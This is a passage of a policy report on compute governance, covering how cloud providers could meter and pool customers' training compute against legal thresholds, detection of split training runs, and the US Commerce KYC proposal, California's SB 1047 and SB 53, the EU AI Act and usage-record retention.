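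Nobody has built the full system. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that a prototype could measure power and that an early version of Nvidia's confidential computing could verify the software on a single node but not across a cluster. They wanted the hardware to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that chips with built-in monitors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, from when a manufacturer began work. Adding monitors to existing chips would be faster. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that there was still no tamper-resistant way to read a chip's counters and no monitoring firmware that an outsider could verify.

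For now, providers have to rely on ordinary counters. These may be good enough if the provider controls the software that reads them, as it can when customers rent virtual machines. They are less reliable if the customer controls the whole machine. An outside regulator would also have little protection against a provider that falsified readings of its own training.

### The gain in accuracy and the loss of privacy

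None of the readings in the June 2026 study contain code, training data or model parameters, as Rahman and Tajdari emphasize. But they reveal much more than a bill does. Several months of readings could show when a customer trains models, how often its runs fail, how efficient its software is and how it divides its chips between research and serving paying users. Some large cloud providers also develop AI models, so a customer might be giving this information to a competitor.

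More detailed measurements carry greater risks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and parameters. They also cite attacks that reconstructed users' text. A provider should therefore collect no more detail than it needs.

To count operations, the provider would need to keep only one average OFU figure per customer per day. That figure would replace the assumed utilization, and the provider could delete the individual readings. This is probably the best trade-off available, since the figure shows how efficiently the customer uses its chips but little about what the customer is doing with them. Classifying workloads requires more detailed readings and gives a less certain answer. The provider could store only the daily share of hours that looked like training, but it could not then recheck the original readings with a better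 classifier.

The provider would not need to collect either figure for most customers. It could wait until a customer had used 700,000 H100-hours, half the floor for the European threshold, and assume that those hours had performed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the most they could have performed at 8-bit precision. If OFU averaged 35 percent from then on, the provider could rule out a crossing until about 2.7 million hours, instead of 1.4 million, without knowing the number format. Starting at 1.4 million hours would be too late, because the ceiling for the earlier hours would already equal the threshold and the provider could not read the counters for past hours.

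## Adding up one customer's use across accounts and providers

A provider can count a customer's operations accurately and still miss a threshold crossing. If a developer trains a model partly on one provider's machines and partly on another's, each provider sees only its own part. The same can happen within one provider if the developer has several accounts and nobody has linked them. A developer may split training deliberately to keep every part below a threshold, but there are also ordinary reasons to split it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that AI companies already train single models across several data centers because it is hard to find enough power for the largest runs in one place.

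Heim and colleagues consider a run spread over one provider's own data centers relatively straightforward to detect, since that provider has all the records. Runs spread over several providers are much harder to detect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists workloads split across accounts, providers or clusters among the unsolved problems of workload classification.

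Seferis and Fist (2026) give the most detailed answer so far in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They call splitting or disguising a workload to avoid regulation "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reports. The parts of a split run may follow one another, each continuing from the last one's parameters, or run at the same time and exchange updates.

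### Five assumptions

The method depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to run the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record certain measurements of each workload without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body.
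5. A developer wants to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months.

The measurements are the type and number of machines, how long the customer uses them, the bandwidth between nodes, the data entering and leaving the cluster, and the energy consumed. Chip-level readings could be added. Seferis and Fist take this list from Heim and colleagues.

The time limit in the fifth assumption is generous, since Seferis and Fist put a typical training run at about 100 days. They want to stretch covert training to three years or more, rather than make it impossible. By then, other developers would have moved on and regulators would have had time to respond.

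### Sorting workloads, then adding them up

One algorithm sorts individual workloads by whether they could be training:

1. Look up the customer's identity and what the customer has declared the workload to be. If the declaration is "training", accept it and stop.
2. Otherwise, calculate the workload's total operations, its rate (the total divided by the duration) and the bandwidth between its nodes.
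3. Compare each of the three with a set level. If all three reach their levels, label the workload "training". If only one or two do, label it "potentially training". If none does, label it "non-training".

Another algorithm adds up the workloads of one customer:

1. Take the customer's workloads and drop those that cannot be training.
2. Go through every period between the start of the earliest workload and the end of the latest.
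3. Add up workloads that ran one after another in that period, and calculate their total operations and average rate.
4. Do the same for workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. Do the same for mixtures of consecutive and simultaneous workloads.
6. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or any rate reaches its own limit, mark the customer for inspection.

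A provider would have to fill some gaps before using this method. As printed, the adding-up algorithm gathers only workloads labeled "potentially training" and leaves out those labeled "training", presumably by mistake. Its input covers only workloads that are running or that the customer has submitted to run later. To add up consecutive parts of a training run, the provider would also need a record of finished workloads.

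### Why recording starts at 10^24 FLOP

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the sorting algorithm's level for total operations at 10^24, a hundred times lower. A provider that recorded only workloads of 10^26 or more would have no records of smaller workloads to add together. With a level of 10^24, a customer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than a hundred parts to keep every part below it. For the same reason, Heim and Egan had earlier recommended monitoring use below the threshold.

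The lower level covers many customers who are far below the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, 10^24 FLOP takes about 702,000 H100-hours, or 1,000 H100s for a month. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs about $3.5 million. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be recorded at a thirtieth of the threshold. Thomson Reuters would probably be recorded too, since its 368 B200s could have done about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in three months at the same utilization.

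In practice the record could start even lower. The sorting algorithm uses "theoretical" operations, which Seferis and Fist do not define. If the term refers to the compute ceiling, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 operations in 12 days instead of a month. Total operations are also only one of three criteria for recording a customer. Another is bandwidth, and Seferis and Fist would set its level near the speed of the best connections between GPUs. A customer whose cluster has such connections could be recorded on the first day of use, whatever the size of the job.

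The same hundredfold margin below the European threshold would put the recording level at 10^23 FLOP. About 100 H100s can perform that much computation in a month, for roughly $350,000.

Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, with few in between. That is plausible for their warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It is less plausible for a recording level of 1 percent, which is well within the range used by companies that adapt existing models or train modest ones of their own.

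A margin also protects against a change in the law. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year, and they expect regulators to revise the thresholds accordingly. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a provider that had recorded workloads from 10^24 up would still have useful past records. But its margin would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold, and it could not recover data on the smaller workloads it hadn't recorded.

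### Why the method also tests the rate

A running total flags large training runs late. A customer running 5,300 H100s continuously at 40 percent utilization takes 18 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and by then the model may be finished. A running total also eventually flags ordinary customers. At the same utilization, 1,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP after eight years, even if they are used only to answer users' questions.

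Providers can see a customer's rate of use much sooner than the total. Splitting a run into consecutive parts does not lower the rate, because each part still needs as many chips as the whole run did at that stage. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the rate as well as the total. If a customer moves from one provider to another, each may see fewer than 10^26 operations, but both can see a cluster large enough to perform that many in a realistic time.

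The limit follows from dividing the threshold by the time allowed:

| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Average rate | H100s at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 29,000 |
| 18 months | 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 5,300 |
| 3 years | 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2,700 |
| 4 years | 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 2,000 |

Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that anyone below it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. That is between 2,000 and 2,700 H100s. A provider should store the limit in FLOP/s rather than as a number of chips, because about 1,200 of the newer B200s can do 16-bit arithmetic as fast as 2,700 H100s.

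Applied literally, this test would catch far too many customers because it has no minimum duration. Someone who rents 3,000 H100s for a week exceeds the three-year rate but performs only about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Averaging over the full three years would remove such cases but make the test no faster than a running total. A compromise might be to average over 90 days. This would exclude most short bursts, and it would flag a customer with 2,700 H100s for inspection after about 8 × 10^24 operations, long before the customer reached 10^26.

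### The least a provider must store

The adding-up algorithm searches through combinations of workloads, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Thirty workloads have more than a billion. This search is not needed to find the largest possible total. Every workload adds operations, so that total is the sum of everything the customer has run. If the sum is below the threshold, no combination can be above it.

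The data-exchange test is then optional as well. It excludes unrelated workloads that run at the same time. A provider willing to flag some customers unnecessarily can skip the test and would not need to keep records of which machines communicated.

How much the provider has to store therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Least data per customer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Has the customer ever used 10^26 FLOP in total? | One running total | Old use never drops out |
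| Has the customer used 10^26 FLOP within any 18 months? | Dated subtotals, for example 19 monthly ones | A month at either end may count only in part |
| How much went into a particular model? | One entry per job, with its start, end, chips and model | The provider may not know the jobs or the models |

For a lifetime total, the provider adds each month's operations to the old figure and can then discard the month's details. For a rolling window, it has to keep dated subtotals so that it knows how much to subtract when an old month drops out. An 18-month window that starts in the middle of a month touches 19 calendar months, which is why there are 19 subtotals. The provider can also use them to calculate each month's average rate.

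Neither kind of total can be divided among models afterwards. If a regulator might later ask how much computing went into one model, the provider has to record each job separately from the start, and somebody has to state which model each job belonged to.

There is a good case for storing accelerator-hours by chip type instead of FLOP. This requires only a few more numbers, and the provider can recalculate FLOP if it later learns the number format or gets a better utilization figure. A running total in FLOP can't be corrected this way because it already includes assumptions about both.

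### Three providers, each below the threshold

Suppose a developer rents H100s from three providers in turn, for six months each. All the figures are invented, and the FLOP counts are calculated assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

| Provider | Months | H100s | H100-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 5,500 | 24.1 million | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| B | 7–12 | 6,000 | 26.3 million | 3.7 × 10^25 |
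| C | 13–18 | 5,000 | 21.9 million | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1–18 | | 72.3 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |

Each provider's records put the developer below the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even at the 16-bit compute ceiling, which ranges from 7.8 to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Only someone with all three totals would see that the developer has used more than 10^26 FLOP.

The customer's total use over 18 months exceeds the threshold, but the busiest 12 months account for only about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A pool that kept only one year of subtotals would therefore miss the crossing.

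In this example, the rate test works without pooled records because each provider can see that the customer is using at least 5,000 H100s, well above the limit of 2,700. The test would fail if the developer used all three providers at the same time, because about 1,830 H100s at each for 18 months would give almost the same total while keeping the rate at every provider below the limit. The rate test is therefore mainly a safeguard against developers who use providers one after another, and pooling is necessary to detect simultaneous use.

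As with a single provider's bill, a sum above 10^26 FLOP does not establish that any one model crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim note that the whole development process can use two to four times as much compute as the training itself. If that were true here, training the model would have taken between 2.6 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below California's. Seferis and Fist therefore label such a customer "to-be-inspected", not "in violation".

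### An argument without a trial

Seferis and Fist base the word "feasible" in their paper's title on a theoretical analysis. They consider the kinds of splitting and disguise they can think of and argue that the algorithms would detect each one. They have not run the algorithms on any provider's data, so the rates of missed cases and false alarms have not been measured. They acknowledge that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training, which makes a realistic test difficult for anyone outside the large providers.

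Part of the argument is convincing without a trial, namely that a developer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot remove the operations that the training requires. The developer can therefore inflate the total but not reduce it, provided the count starts from allocated hardware. The claim is weaker for bandwidth, because newer training methods need less communication between machines.

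Seferis and Fist say their method fails in only one case, when simultaneous parts of a run can work almost independently, because the data-exchange test would not connect them. They think this is unlikely at the frontier. The low-communication experiments they cite cut traffic about 500-fold, but used only 32 GPUs and models of up to a billion parameters. For a frontier model, even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large and regular flow of data. Later evidence counts somewhat against their view. Kryś and colleagues report that startups have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents over ordinary internet connections, although these models performed worse than others of similar size.

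This weakness matters less if all the accounts carry the same verified identity, because the pool can then add up their use without looking at traffic. Otherwise, traffic between machines may be one of the few signs that two accounts belong to the same customer.

### Large inference fleets

A company that serves a popular model to users can easily run more than 2,700 H100s for years. It would exceed the rate limit immediately and the limit on total compute eventually, even if none of that compute was used for training. A workload classifier could filter out some of these cases, but it would need hardware readings and would introduce its own errors.

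Seferis and Fist would rather flag a workload that turns out not to be training than miss one that is. They argue that the false alarms are tolerable because only a few providers and companies can finance frontier training, which they estimate costs around $100 million. That argument is reasonable for inspections. Keeping 2,700 H100s for a year costs about $118 million at $5 per GPU-hour, so the companies that exceed the limit for long are large enough to handle a regulator's questions. The argument does not justify the recording level, which a customer can reach for $3.5 million. Over-flagging at that level mostly affects companies that will never train a frontier model, and it results in a file about them, not an inspection.

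### Knowing that two accounts are one customer

The adding-up algorithm starts from a customer's identity, so it cannot detect that two names belong to one developer. Seferis and Fist treat this problem as solved by their third assumption, arguing that providers already collect identity data. But a customer can falsify that data, and a developer with several legally separate companies can open accounts under each without falsifying anything.

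Egan and Heim propose that providers check customers as banks do, by identifying each customer's beneficial owners (the people who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25 percent of it) and recording an official number such as a tax identification number. They still expect determined customers to hide behind shell companies, and they suggest that a government team investigate the small number of very large buyers directly.

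Cloud providers in the United States have no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department extend export controls to remote use of chips, and providers would then have to verify that buyers and end users were not restricted. These checks would make identities more reliable, but they would not show how much compute a permitted customer was using elsewhere.

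### Pooling the totals

Somebody also has to add up each customer's figures from different providers. Seferis and Fist regard the technical side as easy, since the providers already have the data and only a few of them matter. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting the work across providers to stay below the threshold is impractical for the next generation of models. If such a model needs ten times the threshold's compute, its developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and would struggle to find that many with enough capacity. This argument does not apply to a model that only just crosses the threshold, because its developer would need only two providers.

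The number of providers has also grown, which makes it less reassuring. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking of companies that rent out GPUs, tracked 209 of them in November 2025, up from 124 a year before. Most could not host a whole frontier run, so the assumption of fewer than ten may still hold as worded. But more of them could host part of a run, which needs much less hardware.

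The recording level has to account for customers who split their use across providers. If each provider reports only customers who have used at least 10^24 FLOP with it, a customer could use almost 10^25 FLOP across ten providers without being reported, or nearly a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26. With more than 100 providers, the unreported use could in principle exceed that threshold. A training run is unlikely to be spread across so many providers, but whether a recording level is low enough still depends on how many providers apply it. For the European threshold of 10^25, a recording level of 10^24 would already be doubtful with more than ten providers.

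Seferis and Fist propose that providers protect privacy by reporting customer identifiers instead of legal names. A customer's identifier has to be the same at every provider, or its totals cannot be added. Providers could all scramble the customer's tax number with the same secret key, so that the pooled records could be matched without revealing who the customer was. Without a secret key, anyone with a list of companies' tax numbers could scramble them all and look for matches. Even with a key, the largest customers might be easy to recognize from the size of their clusters.

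Competition law is a further obstacle, because providers would be sharing information about their customers with rivals. Egan and Heim recommend that the US authorities publish guidance or that Congress pass a law specifically protecting such sharing. They cite as precedent a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The basic form of this technique would identify shared customers but not add up their use.

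A central body could receive the totals without showing any provider another's figures, which would avoid much of the competition problem. It would need only an identifier, a month and the accelerator-hours for each type of chip. But a national body would receive nothing from providers abroad unless other governments cooperated, and Seferis and Fist consider agreement among the United States, the European Union and China the main difficulty. They suggest providers might start exchanging information voluntarily before such a body exists. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was advancing too slowly to deal with simultaneous splitting.

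## The 2024 US Commerce proposal and California's SB 1047

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made compute providers report large training runs by foreign customers. That August, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made operators of large clusters check any customer with enough hardware to train a very large model. Neither took effect. Both cover the customer's identity in detail, but neither would have required a provider to count the customer's computing operations.

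### Executive Order 14110

The federal proposal came out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US providers to report when a foreign person did business with them to train a large model that could be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as hacking. Providers would also have to collect the same reports from foreign resellers and make sure that those resellers verified their customers' identities.

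Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used an interim test. The model had to require more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster in a single data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

The second part would have excluded many runs that passed the first. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 50,500 H100s, even at the chip's peak 8-bit rate for dense calculations. But about 29,000 H100s can complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. A foreign customer could have finished the run without meeting the interim test by using a cluster of that size, or by splitting the run between two data centers, each below the required capacity.

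The order also directed Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. This requirement covered large cloud providers as owners of hardware, but they did not have to name the customers who rented it.

### What counts as knowledge of a training run

Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, explains the reasoning. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces the rule's text. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.

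Under the proposed text, a provider must file a report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. A covered transaction is any deal with a foreign person, or on a foreign person's behalf, that "results or could result" in someone training a model of concern. A smaller transaction becomes covered if the plans later change so that it could result in such training.

Commerce based its definition of knowledge on the one in US export controls. A provider has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. The government can infer that awareness when a provider consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

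The rule gives four examples of covered transactions. In one, a foreign company signs a contract to train a model on a provider's machines, and the agreed specifications meet the technical conditions. In another, a US firm invests in a foreign developer, partly in the form of cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. In the other two, a US company trains a model on a foreign client's behalf, and in one of these it realizes only after training has begun that the model will meet the conditions. In all four cases the knowledge comes from a contract, an investment or direct involvement in the training. None of the examples involves a provider that discovers a training run in its own usage records.

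The text also lacks a compute threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later, in separate interpretive rules, and mentioned pre-training compute as one possible condition. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, written the week of the proposal, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) pointed out that the only number in the definition was "at least tens of billions of parameters". A provider cannot tell from a customer's bill how many parameters a model has. Fist argued that providers would need a clearer definition, based on something they could measure in advance.

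### The report and the customer file

The provider has 15 calendar days to report a covered transaction. A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to the provider, which must pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The provider already has some of the required information but would need the customer's help with the rest.

| Item in the report | Where the provider could get it |
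|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, owners, payment details, contact details and IP addresses | Account records |
| Estimated number of operations in the training run | The customer's plan, or a calculation from the rented hardware |
| Expected start and completion dates | The customer, or roughly from the contract |
| Training practices, including "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators" | The provider's inventory for the type of chip, the customer for anything else |
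| How the customer protects the model's parameters, and major security incidents in the past four years | The customer |

The quoted phrase in the table is garbled, but it probably means the model of the main accelerator, such as the H100, which a provider knows because it rented out the chip. Fist took it to cover information about the AI model. He asked whether a French AI lab would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to track what it was developing. Even if the phrase refers only to chips, "training practices" is broad enough to justify some of his concern.

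The number of operations is a forecast. The provider must correct a report that was inaccurate when filed and must answer follow-up questions within 15 days, but it does not have to report how many operations the run actually took. A provider could therefore copy the customer's estimate into the form without ever checking it against the billed hours.

Apart from these reports, each provider must run a customer identification program. For every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, the provider records a name, an address, means of payment, an email address, a phone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access. It also records how it checked the identity and resolved discrepancies. It keeps this file for at least two years after the account is closed or last used. Commerce chose two years to give law enforcement agencies time to obtain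 the file if they suspected misuse.

The required records don't include the chips, hours or regions a customer used. A provider that stored only the minimum would keep a customer's login times for two years, but would have no record of how many machines the customer had rented.

Other choices also limit the file's usefulness for adding up compute. Commerce decided against requiring national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome, so matching one customer's accounts at several providers would be harder. The rule also stops applying once a provider has established that a customer and all its owners are US persons, so it would exclude most American developers. It would also exclude foreign subsidiaries of US providers, because Commerce did not count them as US providers.

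### A duty to report without a duty to meter

The proposed rule would have required providers to report what they knew or had reason to believe. It would not have required them to count accelerator-hours, measure utilization or keep a running total, though several provisions would still have pushed them to look at usage.

The Commerce proposal's most direct provision is an annual certification. Each provider would have to describe the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it uses to detect a training run of concern, and its procedures for identifying foreign customers who want to conduct one. The rule would not set a minimum standard for these tools. But Commerce could inspect a provider it considered risky and recommend further measures, and a provider that reported having no tools would probably be inspected.

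The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million. If a foreign customer spent that much on one, the penalty for failing to report it could reach $700 million. A willful violation could also lead to up to 20 years in prison. According to the Bureau's explanation, a provider that "should know" of such a transaction and does not report it commits a violation. A cautious provider would therefore presumably have monitored its largest foreign accounts even if the rule did not require it.

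*Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Akin, described the proposal as imposing "monitoring" obligations. This fairly describes the rule's likely effect, though the proposed text leaves the method of monitoring to the provider.

It is less clear what a provider would have had to conclude from its billing records. Fist thought that hardware configuration and chip-hours could reveal a lot. He suggested that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not running an ordinary website. But that customer could be serving a finished model to users, which is not a covered transaction. Fist expected providers to need more detailed checks to avoid false alarms and missed runs. The interim test was also narrow enough that it would have excluded his example, since 20,000 H100s have less than half the required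 capacity even in 8-bit arithmetic.

Commerce asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model of concern. If it had chosen a threshold in accelerator-hours, every provider would have had to keep a running total for every foreign customer to notice when one reached it. The rule would then have required metering in practice, though only of foreign customers.

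### The case for the rule and the comments

The Commerce Department mainly argued that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can obtain any records. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. The department worried that the same anonymity would let such groups train AI models to assist or automate their attacks.

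Fist's case for the rule was about export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from American data centers. A cloud provider can cut off a particular customer, whereas an export ban treats every buyer in a country alike. Fist also saw an advantage in keeping foreign customers on American clouds, where the United States could at least observe them. He compared the approach to financial regulation, where the dollar's central role helps the US government trace illicit money.

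Industry commented on identity checks before the AI provisions existed. The Bureau's document summarizes 21 responses to a September 2021 notice, issued two years before Executive Order 14110. Many respondents supported record-keeping across a broad range of cloud services. Others argued that skilled attackers would get around identity checks, and most expected the requirements to be burdensome. Respondents also reported that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account but normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

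These responses address the customer file but not the metering of training, which the 2021 notice did not raise. Commerce used them in the 2024 text. Several respondents had asked for risk-based procedures instead of a fixed checklist, and the proposed program lets each provider design its own checks, as long as they give it a reasonable belief about who the customer is. Fist doubted that the checks would stop the most important targets, who could afford false documents and shell companies.

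### SB 1047 and capacity as a trigger

California's bill applied to customers of any nationality. It required cluster operators to follow written procedures when a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model", according to the official digest reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. A covered model was, broadly, one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

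The words "would be sufficient" make the trigger depend on what the hardware could do. A customer who rented enough chips would set it off even if they left them idle or used them only for inference. The operator would therefore have to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model. Under an earlier version of the bill, which Foley (2024), another law firm, summarized in July, the operator would instead have assessed whether the customer intended to deploy one.

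A trigger based on capacity has a practical advantage because the operator can apply it when signing the contract. It needs no telemetry or job records, and it works for a cluster rented at a flat fee, where the bill may not list hours.

But the operator would still have to decide how much computing the hardware could do, and the trigger specifies neither a time period nor a utilization rate. Suppose the customer with 500 machines, or 4,000 H100s, signs a one-year contract. The 8-bit compute ceiling is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, the estimate is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold. At $5 per GPU-hour, the year costs $175 million, which meets the cost condition in either case. The operator would have to follow the procedures if it took "sufficient" to mean "possible", but not if it took the word to mean "likely in practice".

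Customers who buy gradually are harder to detect. A customer who rents by the hour and adds machines every month may never make a single purchase large enough to set off the trigger. The operator would notice only by adding up past use, which would require records of the customer from before the total became significant. The trigger therefore lets the operator avoid metering customers who reserve a whole cluster in advance, but not those who build up their use over time.

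When a customer reached the trigger, the operator had to collect basic administrative information and keep a log of the IP addresses the customer used, with the date and time of each access. It also had to provide records of these steps to California's Attorney General on request. The retention period appears to have been seven years. As in the Commerce proposal, the records identified the customer and its logins but did not include accelerator-hours or operations.

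SB 1047 went further than the federal text in one respect. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators would have to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. According to Foley's summary, the July version also covered resources used to operate customers' models. An operator that rents out bare machines does not know which of them are training which model, so in an emergency it might have to turn off everything the customer had rented, including services for ordinary users.

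### What SB 53 kept

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It also kept a version of CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, but only sets up a consortium to design it.

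The law left out the duties of cluster operators. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the law as mainly requiring large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the state. AGORA's summary of the law lists similar duties and none for companies that only rent out hardware.

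Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold. A developer may therefore have to add up compute used on several rented clusters. SB 53 does not require the operators of those clusters to keep records that could confirm the total.

### The European division of duties

The EU AI Act also puts the duty on the company that develops the model. The developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. For any general-purpose model, the developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used, the training time and the energy consumption, which the authorities can request. Erben and colleagues point out in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that such requests cannot expose a developer who invents consistent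 figures. The requests also do not help with a model that the developer never declares.

A cloud provider's records could address both problems. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible, since the large providers already collect much of the necessary data and have the expertise to analyze it. They suggest that a regulator could compare a declared amount of compute with the provider's records for that customer. It could also require providers to identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, and then look for companies that had placed a model on the European market without notifying anyone.

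The legal side is much harder. According to the study, about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments, above all the United States. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop models, and a regulator would gain little from a check when the developer and the provider belong to the same company.

Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary arrangement in which the Commission would encourage developers to ask their cloud providers for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. The providers would have no legal obligation to supply it. This arrangement fits well with the study's proposal that developers' notifications include details such as the size of the cluster for each phase of training and the shortest and longest expected duration. A provider could confirm the cluster from its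 contract and, after training, the actual hours from its billing records.

A developer that had understated its compute would have no reason to ask for such proof. If most large developers routinely submitted it, a refusal might at least prompt the Commission to ask questions. The arrangement does not help detect a developer that never declares its model, because nobody would request the records.

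### The position in December 2026

No compute threshold in force in December 2026 requires providers to meter their customers or report a crossing. The Commerce proposal has not changed this. AGORA's March 2025 copy of the text lists it as proposed but not enacted. CNAS found in 2026 that US cloud providers still had no binding duty even to verify their customers.

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the presidential instruction to require reports on training runs and checks by foreign resellers. The customer identification program is based on a separate order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and which the revocation left in place. Commerce could in principle finish only that half of the rule. Providers would then have to keep identity files on foreign customers for two years, but would not have to report what those customers trained.

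Commerce had proposed a second rule in September 2024 to carry out the order's reporting requirements for developers and owners of clusters. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, it applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, with a network speed of 300 gigabits per second instead of the order's 100. Owners would have notified the department every quarter of their plans for the next six months. If Commerce had adopted the rule, it would have learned how much hardware a provider had, but not how much of it each customer used. Trump revoked the underlying order four months after the proposal.

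The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would control who may use chips remotely without limiting how much they use, so a permitted customer could still train a model of any size.

In the European Union, checks through cloud providers remain a suggestion in a study that does not represent the Commission's position. Ansari found that the United Kingdom also relies on developers' own figures.

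## Retention of usage records, compared with bank cash reports and telephone bills

No compute rule sets a retention period for cloud usage records, so how long they last depends on tax law, business needs and software defaults. Heim and colleagues found that providers usually set different retention periods for different records and keep them for as long as regulation or their own business requires. Providers generally do not publish the periods for internal metering data. The periods for records that customers can see are easier to find, and some are much shorter than the time it takes to train and update a model.

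### What would be left of an 18-month run

Invoices are kept longest because tax authorities may ask to see them. The usual minimum is three years in the United States, six in the United Kingdom and eight in Germany, which lowered it from ten in 2025. But an invoice may list only sums of money, not hours of use. AWS can refill a billing file with up to 36 months of past usage, so it must keep the underlying data at least that long. Once AWS has delivered a file to the customer's storage, the customer decides when to delete it.

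How long job records last depends on software settings. Slurm keeps them indefinitely unless the administrator sets a limit. Kubernetes deletes its log of cluster events after an hour by default, so keeping a longer history requires a separate tool. HyperPod's usage reports go back 180 days by default. AWS lets the administrator choose a longer period when setting up the reports, usually before anyone knows whether the records will matter.

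Telemetry tends to disappear fastest. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, keeps one-minute readings for 15 days, five-minute averages for 63 days and hourly averages for 455 days. It receives GPU readings only if the customer installs software to send them. Prometheus, a free monitoring program common on Kubernetes clusters, deletes its readings after 15 days by default.

Suppose a customer rents 5,300 H100s for 18 months, enough for about 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows how much of those 18 months each record would still cover if someone checked at the end of the run, one year later, or two years later.

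| Record | How long it lasts | At the end | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Usually 3 to 8 years, depending on the country | All | All | All or nearly all |
| AWS billing data | At least 36 months | All | All | At least the last 12 months |
| Slurm job records | Until the administrator deletes them | All | All | All |
| CloudWatch, hourly averages | 455 days | Last 15 months | Last 3 months | None |
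| HyperPod reports | 180 days by default | Last 6 months | None | None |
| CloudWatch, one-minute readings | 15 days | Last 15 days | None | None |
| Prometheus readings | 15 days by default | Last 15 days | None | None |

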